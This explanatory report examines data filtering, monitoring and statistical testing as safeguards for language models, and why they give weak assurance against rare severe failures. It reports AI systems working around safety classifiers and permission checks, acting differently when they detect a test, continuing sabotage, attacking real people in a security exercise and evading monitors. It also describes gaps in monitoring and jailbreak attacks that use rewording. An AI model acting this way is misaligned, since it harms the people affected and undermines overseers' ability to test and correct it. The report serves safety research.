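# Training-data curation and monitoring as safeguards for deployed language models, and why they give weak assurance against rare severe failures

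## What safeguards do deployed language models rely on?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer language models to the public. Many customers now use them as agents, meaning that the model operates other software (a browser, a code editor, a company's email) and takes many steps with little supervision. Harm can arise from misuse, when a person gets the model to help with something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, or from misalignment, when the model does something that neither its user nor its developer wanted.

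Developers lower both risks partly through data curation, which means choosing what a model learns from, and partly through monitoring. In monitoring, automated systems read a deployed model's inputs, outputs, actions or written reasoning and flag or block some of them. There is good reason to think these safeguards reduce the amount of harm. It is much less clear that they justify confidence about the worst harms, which might happen once in many millions of uses and could not be undone.

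### One request, from the corpus to the log

A graduate student might ask ChatGPT why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. Most people who ask this are doing ordinary science, but the same advice could help someone grow a virus as a weapon. Specialists call such knowledge dual-use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, lists this kind of troubleshooting among the forms of help the company restricts.

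OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages from OpenAI's own crawler, material from partners, conversations from users whose settings allow it, and synthetic text from earlier OpenAI models. Before training, the company removes duplicates and poor-quality pages and applies filters, which are rules or classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) used to exclude certain documents or tokens. Filtering out all of virology would leave the model unable to give a student a useful answer about it, but with no filtering the model would retain that knowledge for anyone able to extract it.

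Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. The model predicts each next token in the corpus, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve the predictions. By the end, the model has learned a good deal of virology but has not been trained in when to share it.

Post-training teaches a model how to respond. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of good answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. The reward may come from human preferences or from another model that applies written principles. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that precedes the answer.

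When a user asks a deployed model a question, the model may answer or refuse. Meanwhile, a separate, fast classifier checks whether the conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model specially trained in safety policy places the drafted response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until a separate check clears it or stops it permanently.

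The exchange may then go into a log, depending on what the developer has promised about privacy. OpenAI has agreed with some customers to retain no data. Where logs exist, developers can search them for patterns that the live systems missed. OpenAI sends accounts that exceed risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers, who can restrict or ban the account. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another step that Anthropic has added. After each response, the system appends a short instruction asking the model to assess the conversation. The model reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a human should look, and whether the model refused, and adds a sentence of explanation.

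A filter or monitor can wrongly block a harmless question, such as one from a virology student, or let a harmful one through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and recall is the share of harmful items that it catches. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, depends on both of these rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are harmful. Because virology students vastly outnumber bioterrorists, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

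### What else developers use

Several of the safeguards applied to the student's question are neither curation nor monitoring in any strict sense. *Frontier Mitigations* (Frontier Model Forum, June 2025), a technical report from the AI industry's own body, divides the full set of safeguards into five classes. The report concerns severe harms from weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or do AI research autonomously.

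| Class | What developers do | Difficulties that the Forum acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Filter training data; try to remove dangerous knowledge after training | Much knowledge is dual-use, and a prompt or further training can put it back |
| Behavioural alignment | Train the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep appropriate goals when it acts alone | Further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo it |
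| Detection and intervention | Classify inputs, outputs, activations or reasoning; then block, end the session or call in a human | Catching more harm tends to mean flagging more harmless use |
| Access control | Verify users, release in stages, confine agents to isolated environments | Checks on identity and use burden legitimate researchers and their privacy |
| Supporting ecosystem | Share threat information; support pathogen surveillance and the screening of DNA orders | Developers are often not the main actors |

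Filtering belongs to the first class and monitoring to the third. Curation in the broad sense also includes part of the second, because someone has to choose the examples that teach a model to refuse. The Forum advised developers to combine filtering with other measures, because models can assemble a dangerous capability from innocuous pieces, such as general chemistry and unrelated optimization methods. It wrote that in mid-2025 developers relied more on measures that act after deployment, which they could implement and assess more reliably.

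The documents the companies published in late 2026 fit that description. OpenAI's card for Astra covers filtering in one sentence, and the only specific purpose it gives is reducing personal information. The company's training summary also mentions filtering for "quality and safety". For material that is illegal in the European Union, the summary lists measures that may include keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. It does not name any scientific subject that OpenAI removes. OpenAI partly credits changes in the composition of its pretraining data for Astra's better behaviour, but does not describe those changes.

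Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is just as brief, stating that the company used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, published a year earlier, mentions deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering in one sentence. An outsider can't tell from statements like these which dangerous subjects a company filtered, if any, or how much the filters missed.

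OpenAI says far more about monitoring. For Astra, it extended a misalignment monitor it had been using internally to outside customers. The monitor reads an agent's chain of thought, its actions and the rest of the conversation for signs such as unauthorized transfers of sensitive data or destructive changes that the user did not request, and it can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI acknowledges several gaps. One of its programming interfaces, Chat Completions, has no such monitoring because, OpenAI says, the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. Some requests through another interface carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor cannot join them into a complete record or pause them automatically. The monitor also runs without delaying the agent's work, so harm can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is harder to monitor than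 its predecessor, a finding that rests largely on tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitors.

Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) divides its mitigations into model training, safeguards at the time of use, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, "AI control" (measures designed to contain a model that might work against its overseers), and trusted access.

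Calling data curation and monitoring the main safeguards is a judgement that one can reasonably dispute. OpenAI, for example, describes the alignment of the model itself as its "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour, and monitoring as an additional layer. It also invests heavily in testing before release. One measured portion of its automated search for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, and four outside firms also looked for jailbreaks.

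Developers also rely on limits on access. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model, but anyone can use Fable, which has strict biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI's access programme for biology might have allowed the answer if the student had belonged to a vetted laboratory.

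There is still a case for treating curation and monitoring as the main safeguards. Refusals come largely from chosen examples, and OpenAI keeps monitoring in place for people admitted to its access programmes. A model's own refusals are sometimes not enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, so other layers have to make up the difference in real use. But reinforcement learning, pre-release testing and identity checks are also safeguards, and any assessment of a model's overall safety has to include them.

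### Average risk and the worst cases

Average risk is the number of failures across all uses of a model, divided by the number of uses. A rare severe failure is one that is very unlikely in any single use but causes grave or irreversible harm. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a stated kind of failure is rarer than a stated limit. A general statement that a model is "safer than the last one" specifies neither the kind of failure nor the limit. Engineers in other industries set out their arguments for assurance as safety cases, and some AI developers have begun to adopt the format.

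Anthropic's figure of 0.01% is an average that would allow up to a hundred workarounds in a million completions. Whether that is tolerable depends on what each workaround did. If an agent skipped a broken permission check to finish a coding task, an engineer can notice, undo the change and fix the check, but nobody can take back a hospital's patient records once an agent has leaked them.

In the 2021 essay *Low-stakes alignment*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used this difference to distinguish low-stakes from high-stakes settings. In a low-stakes setting, no small set of decisions matters much. Developers can watch for errors, collect them and retrain the model before the damage adds up, so the model only needs to perform well on average over a long period. In a high-stakes setting, a single error may cause harm that correcting the model afterwards can't undo. Anthropic's *Risk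 Report* (2026) makes a related distinction, with separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats from the company's internal use of its models. For the kinds of misalignment those arguments cover, though, Anthropic considers mitigation likely for both types of threat.

A safeguard that is good enough for low-stakes use can be inadequate for high-stakes use. A monitor that reads an agent's work shortly after the fact suits low-stakes use very well, since its alarms give developers the errors they need for retraining. In high-stakes use, the harm may be done before the alarm is raised. It isn't always obvious which setting applies. OpenAI argues that a dangerous answer about biology getting past one layer of defence is less worrying than it sounds, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If that is right, a catastrophe of this kind requires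 a long run of failures, and each one gives the developer another chance to notice the attacker's account. The argument is weaker for an agent that already has access to important systems, because a single action might do the damage.

A made-up example shows how far the average and the worst cases can come apart. Suppose 99.9% of what people ask of a model is ordinary and 0.1% is unusual: strange combinations of circumstances, say, or deliberate attacks. At first the model fails on 1% of ordinary inputs and 20% of unusual ones. The developer then improves the training data and adds a monitor. Failures on ordinary inputs drop to 0.1%, while nothing changes for the unusual ones. Per million uses, the count looks like this:

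| Inputs | Uses | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999,000 | 9,990 | 999 |
| Unusual | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,190 (1.02%) | 1,199 (0.12%) |
| Unusual inputs' share of failures | | 2% | 17% |

The average failure rate has fallen by 88%, and the model is much better for most users. But unusual cases are no safer than before, and they now account for a sixth of the remaining failures. If each unusual failure is a thousand times as harmful as an ordinary one, total harm has fallen by only about 4%, from 209,990 units to 200,999.

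If *q* is the share of unusual inputs, *u* their failure rate and *o* the failure rate on ordinary inputs, the average failure rate is (1 − *q*)*o* + *qu*. The first term cannot be negative, so *u* is at most the average divided by *q*. With an average of 0.12% and a *q* of 0.1%, that limit is above 100%, so someone who knew only the average could not rule out that the model fails on every unusual input. To show from the average alone that *u* is below 1%, the developer would need an average below 0.001%, or one failure in 100,000 uses.

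The example assumes that the 20% stays fixed, but in practice it may not. Better training can also improve behavior on unusual inputs, and developers test for this directly. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of a fixed set of adversarial prompts about severe biological harm, while Astra refused 98.2%. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker model that was not used in Astra's training, so the gain is unlikely to be just memorization.

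Tests like this estimate *u* for the hard cases that someone thought to build. They don't measure *q*, and OpenAI warns against reading results from its difficult and long-tail tests as rates in ordinary use. They also can't cover unusual inputs that nobody anticipated. For those, a developer has to argue from the tests it did run, and the strength of that argument depends first on the number of tests.

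## How much evidence would show that severe failures are rare enough?

Suppose a developer tests a new model on a random sample of 10,000 risky requests of the kind its users will send, and the model handles every one safely. The failure rate might be zero, but a model that fails once in every 5,000 such requests would also pass about 14% of the time, so the result can't rule out that rate. The developer needs to know how high the failure rate could be without the test having revealed it.

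### The rule of three

Let *p* be the unknown failure rate and *n* the number of tests, and assume the tests are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances in the next. The model passes a single test with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians set the limit at the value of *p* for which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

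(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which leaves

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were higher than the bound, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

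For 10,000 clean tests, the bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If a service handled 2.5 billion requests a day and one in 10,000 were risky, the model would receive 250,000 risky requests a day. At a failure rate of 0.03%, it would fail on 75 of them.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 750 a day |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 75 a day |
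| 1 million | 0.0003% | 274 a year |
| 274 million | about 1 in 91 million | 1 a year |

The last row is based on the service's 91 million risky requests a year. To bring the limit down to one failure in 91 million requests, the developer needs three times as many tests without a failure. Testing on the service's own traffic would therefore take three years without a failure. Developers replace their models long before that, and they have to restart the count each time unless they have a good argument that the new model fails no more often than the old one. If the model fails once in *n* tests, the limit is about 4.7/*n*, and the same claim would take about 433 million tests.

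A rate of one failure a year is only an average, so the number in any given year can vary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that fails once in a million requests and receives a million requests a day. It averages one failure a day, but some days have none and others have two or more. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or 63%. (A footnote in the paper rounds this to 1, using an approximation that works only when the expected number of failures is well below one.) By the same arithmetic, a service that averages one failure a year has a 63% chance of at least one in any given year. If the failure were a catastrophe, a developer might want that chance to be below 1%, and showing that it is would take around 27 billion clean tests.

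### The same problem in aircraft software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and when aircraft makers began using computers for flight control, they had to ask whether tests could show that the software met this target. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single test rig.

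Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could establish very low failure rates without an impractical amount of testing. They found that this was true even of models that extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. Running several separately written versions of a program side by side helps enormously if the versions fail independently, but they argued that an experiment to establish independence at such low failure rates would also take impractically long.

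In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They treated reliability as a belief to be updated with evidence. They showed that someone who starts with no knowledge of a system's reliability, and then sees it run for some time without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure.

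If tests are independent and every failure rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely before testing, then after *n* tests without a failure, the chance that the next *m* uses are also free of failures is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 10,000 clean tests, the imaginary service would have a 4% chance of getting through its first day without a failure. After 274 million, it would have a 75% chance of getting through a year without one.

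No developer starts out that ignorant. Earlier models may have behaved well, the company trained this one to refuse, and there are other safeguards. These facts can justify some optimism before testing. Littlewood and Strigini accepted such evidence, including experience with similar systems and mathematical proofs about the software, but argued that it rarely supports more than modest confidence, so it can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. A developer who has run 10,000 tests and claims a failure rate below one in 91 million is relying almost entirely on evidence other than the tests.

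Language models can be tested faster than aircraft because a company can run many copies at once, so hundreds of millions of tests require money and computing power but don't take centuries. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an automated search through roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which a model had reached the real internet from a test environment. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity.

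That is more transcripts than the 274 million in the table, but the rule of three doesn't apply to them because they came largely from safety tests and training environments, and the search was for one type of failure. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the fourth incident because it left out some of the transcripts in which the model had internet access. A larger sample from the same incomplete set would have missed it too.

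### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The rule of three treats a test as one event with one failure rate. With a language model, chance affects both which request arrives and which answer the model produces. The software normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns, so a model can refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. Safety tests often collect only one or a few answers per request.

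Angell and colleagues measured how much this hides. They gave 313 harmful requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT, without adding any jailbreak, to five fairly small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. First they took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next token. Then they drew 10,000 answers to each request with the usual randomness switched on. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful.

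| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the single-answer test, Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to one request out of 313. With 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 56 of them. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers took few samples, but less safe once they took more than 1,000.

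Errors by the judge could account for some of this. Wrongly marking one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would be enough to put 63% of the requests in the right-hand column. Olmo's result gives some reassurance, because a false-positive rate above about 2 in 100,000, spread evenly over the requests, would have put more than the observed 17.9% of its requests in that column. But Llama's answers may be harder to judge than Olmo's, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

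Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is too expensive for routine testing. Angell and colleagues therefore turned to importance sampling, an established technique for estimating the chance of rare events. They alter a copy of the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, draw answers from the copy, and then correct for the alteration. The estimated failure probability for one request is

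(1/*k*) × Σ [*P*₀(*x*ᵢ)/*P*₁(*x*ᵢ)] × *h*(*x*ᵢ)

where *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the *k* answers from the copy, *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the probabilities that the original and the copy assign to an answer, and *h* is 1 for an answer that the judge considers harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the copy once in ten, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely to come from the copy. About 50 of 500 answers from the copy will be harmful. To estimate the original's rate, we weight each of these by 0.001, which gives 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000, the correct rate. Five hundred answers from the original would most likely have included no harmful ones.

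If the copy differs too much from the original, a few answers with enormous weights will dominate the sum. The researchers therefore test alterations of different strengths on a tenth of the requests and keep the one that should give the steadiest estimates. With 1,000 answers per request, their results mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and they estimate that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts, in tests with 20 leading questions for each. It reduced the number of samples needed more for sycophancy, which was rarer.

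The factor of 20 reduces the number of answers needed per request, but the developer still has to try just as many different requests. Angell and colleagues could check their estimates against ordinary sampling only down to failure rates of roughly one in 10,000, because 10,000 samples can't measure anything much rarer. One of their estimates, for a request to Phi-4, is five in a trillion, which none of their experiments could confirm. If the altered copy hardly ever produces some type of harmful answer that the original can give, the estimate will probably omit it with no sign that anything is missing. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers of a closed model usually don't have. Angell and colleagues did not try it on reasoning models, agents or long conversations, where many of the severe risks lie.

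Their most worrying result is that rewording a request can greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer. They had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 paraphrases each of 309 of the requests, without trying to trick the model being tested. (Grok refused to rephrase the other four, which touched on biosecurity.) For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. Ordinary sampling confirmed the general effect. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 answers each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst paraphrases. A developer who measures the risk for one wording very precisely may therefore learn little about the risk when the next user asks the same thing in different words.

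Evaluators can predict how often bad wordings turn up in a large collection. If *F* is the share of requests whose failure probability lies below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds that threshold is 1 − *F*ⁿ. Angell and colleagues estimated *F* from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and predicted the remaining 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, since a random split will usually put paraphrases of the same request on both sides. The formula is also uninformative for thresholds above the worst failure probability in the sample, because the estimated *F* there is 1 and the predicted chance is always zero.

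### Forecasting from the worst results so far

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates beyond the worst case in the sample. It defines a request's elicitation probability as the chance that the request produces the unwanted behaviour, and examines how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases.

In a made-up example, a developer tests 1,000 requests. The tenth-worst, which marks the top 1%, produces a harmful answer once in 100 million attempts (10⁻⁸), and the worst, which marks the top 0.1%, does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent halves between the top 1% and the top 0.1%. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 requests will produce a harmful answer once in 100 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 will do so once in ten. The developer therefore has reason to expect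 some harmful answers, even though none appeared in testing.

Jones and colleagues plot −log(−log *r*), where *r* is the elicitation probability, against the logarithm of the number of requests. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line at the far end of the plot for a broad class of distributions. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it.

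They tested this on requests for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using a language model to generate 100,000 requests for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the data did worse, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

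A second set of experiments tested for misaligned actions. A model answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, and one option in each question involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 in the cases that matter most, where that option had never been the more likely choice during testing.

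For a developer who can test thousands of requests but not millions, this is a real improvement on counting failures, but it does not give a bound. Because the forecasts are too low a third of the time, a high forecast can warn a developer of trouble, but a low one gives much weaker grounds for going ahead. Jones and colleagues leave margins of error to later work. Most of their experiments also used the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little computation, as a stand-in for harm. When they instead sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

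Jones and colleagues also forecast across at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 10,000 tests to the imaginary service's 91 million requests a year takes nearly four. They expect the line to hold at larger scales, but checking this would require running the tests that the forecast is supposed to replace.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much rarer events in a much simpler setting. They gave random strings of tokens to tiny models with one, two or four layers and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under ordinary sampling.

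Importance sampling gave the best estimates. This version searches for inputs that make the target token more likely, then corrects for having chosen them. Wu and Hilton's alternative, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs without searching for failing ones. It splits each record into two statistically uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real observations into more than 4 billion artificial ones, some of which may lead the model to output the target token. Activation extrapolation gave better estimates than ordinary sampling.

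Wu and Hilton still find the second approach interesting, because a search for an example can fail. They describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function that no one can feasibly run backwards to find an input that gives a particular output. One can still estimate the output's probability by treating the function as random. A dangerous behaviour that appears only under some obscure condition might be similar, and then a method that doesn't need an example would be very useful. So far, the approach works only modestly, on single tokens, in models far smaller than commercial ones.

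### When tests differ from use

All these methods assume that the tests resemble real use. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this. They vary the number of requests between testing and deployment but draw the requests from the same source, and their simulated attackers don't adapt to the model's defences. Real attackers adapt, and ordinary users use a model in ways its developer never tried.

The rule of three shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 clean tests involved some unusual kind of request. Ten clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% on such requests. If they make up 1% of the risky requests in real use, rather than 0.1% as in testing, the service could fail on 650 of them a day, compared with the 75 failures a day that the developer calculated.

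Tests can also be less independent than they look. Suppose a developer writes 200 scenarios and produces 50 variants of each, for a total of 10,000 tests. If the variants of a scenario always pass or fail together, the developer effectively has only 200 tests, and the bound rises to 1.5%, or 3,750 failures a day. The paraphrasing results suggest that variants often have quite different outcomes, so the effective number should be higher than 200, but it's rarely the full 10,000.

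Developers can benefit from the mismatch between tests and real use by making the tests harder. If the model fails 100 times as often on test requests as on real ones, 10,000 tests without a failure provide as much evidence as a million failure-free tests on ordinary requests. This is a good reason for the adversarial testing that companies already do. But the factor of 100 is hard to justify for failures that nobody has seen yet. Models also seldom get through hard tests without failing. For example, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 1.8% of the adversarial biology prompts that OpenAI used.

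### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Monitoring in real use could catch some of what such tests miss, but the UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the institute's accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

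Suppose a model suspects a test nine times out of ten, and a sceptic throws out every result in which it did. Out of 10,000 tests without a failure, 1,000 would remain, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, or up to 750 failures a day in the imaginary service. Throwing out all those results is harsh, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. It may also be just as suspicious in real use, in which case the tests are representative.

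It would help to know how often suspicion changes what the model does. Anthropic has tried to measure something close to this by examining a model's internal activity during automated audits and scoring whether awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Mythos 5.2 reached the scoring threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Throwing out 43% of the tests would leave 5,700 and a limit of about 130 failures a day. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size, or of whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse. Without those estimates, nobody can correct a test result for the effect of awareness.

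The greatest concern is a model that deliberately behaves well when it detects a test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that can deceive and can tell when it is being tested might appear harmless in testing and act differently after release. It also expects more capable models to be better at hiding this awareness. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the model would pass them all.

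A clean result can depend heavily on how the test is set up. The UK's AISI found no case in which a model sabotaged research without prompting. But when it tested whether models would continue a sabotage attempt, Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI also raises models' growing awareness of being evaluated as a concern about such tests.

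A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. During a security exercise at the institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. A failure in a test should therefore still be counted even if the model had guessed that it was a test.

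### Errors in judging and breaks in the curve

A person or program also has to decide which answers are failures. If this judge catches only half of all failures, a test with no detected failures gives an upper bound of 150 failures a day instead of 75. If it can't recognize a certain type of failure at all, no number of tests can limit how often that type might occur. When AISI used an automated monitor to count attempts at cheating in its tests, it checked the monitor against examples that people had found by hand, and still treated the counts as lower bounds. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that their judge would miss.

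A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in a million would produce about 274 false alarms over 274 million tests. Experts would have to examine each one, and unless they could confidently dismiss them all, the developer couldn't claim that the tests found no failures.

Forecasting methods also depend on the tail being smooth, meaning that the worst requests among a million continue the pattern of the worst among a thousand. This is plausible when failures come from the same general weakness in varying degrees, and the results of Jones and colleagues support it over the range they tested. It is much less plausible for a failure with a specific trigger, such as a hidden instruction that someone planted in the training data, or a new jailbreak that works on almost any request. If the test set doesn't include the trigger, every request in it may have a negligible failure probability, and a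 line fitted to the ten highest values will show no sign of the jump that the trigger would cause.

Developers can look for such breaks by searching for inputs that cause failures, but finding none does not show that none exist. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concluded in February that reliable safety testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, describes the world's frameworks for managing AI risk as "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks". Bengio and colleagues also report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully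 help novices develop biological weapons.

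## What does removing dangerous material from training data achieve?

Filtering is attractive mainly because a model that never learned how to make a virus spread more easily can't explain it, even if a user rewords the request or uses a jailbreak. Refusals and monitors leave that knowledge in the model, so one failure is enough to expose it.

Several research groups have tested filtering by training models from scratch with and without dangerous material. Filtering removes dangerous knowledge, often with little effect on the model's other abilities. But people can put the knowledge back, in one case for less than $80 of computing, and a filtered model can still use dangerous text that appears in its prompt. Most of the detailed evidence also comes from models far smaller than the ones companies sell.

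### How developers filter a corpus

A developer first has to decide what the model shouldn't know. "Dangerous biology" is too vague for a computer to apply, so many researchers use WMDP, a public multiple-choice test written by specialists. Its biology questions serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They cover subjects such as viral genetics and the history of bioweapons but are not dangerous themselves.

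Next, the developer builds a classifier from documents labelled by whether they contain the target knowledge. The classifier scores every document in the corpus, and the developer removes those that score above a threshold. A lower threshold removes more harmful documents but also more useful ones.

The developer then trains a new model from scratch on the remaining data, which is expensive. The alternative is to erase knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. But current unlearning methods mostly hide the knowledge, and a little further training brings it back.

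Finally, researchers compare the filtered model with a model of the same size trained on the same amount of unfiltered text. To keep the amounts equal, they replace the documents they removed with others. The filter has worked if the filtered model does worse on the dangerous subject and about as well on everything else.

Suppose a corpus has 400 million documents, of which 0.5%, or 2 million, are harmful. A list of suspicious keywords flags 98% of the harmful documents and 8% of the harmless ones. The developer can either remove every flagged document or run a second, more thorough classifier on them and remove only those it also classifies as harmful. Of the documents it checks, the second classifier correctly identifies 95% of the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones.

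| Filter | Harmful documents left in | Useful documents lost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 40,000 | 31.8 million | 6% |
| Keywords, then classifier | 138,000 | 3.2 million | 37% |

The second stage saves nearly 29 million useful documents, but more than triples the number of harmful ones that remain.

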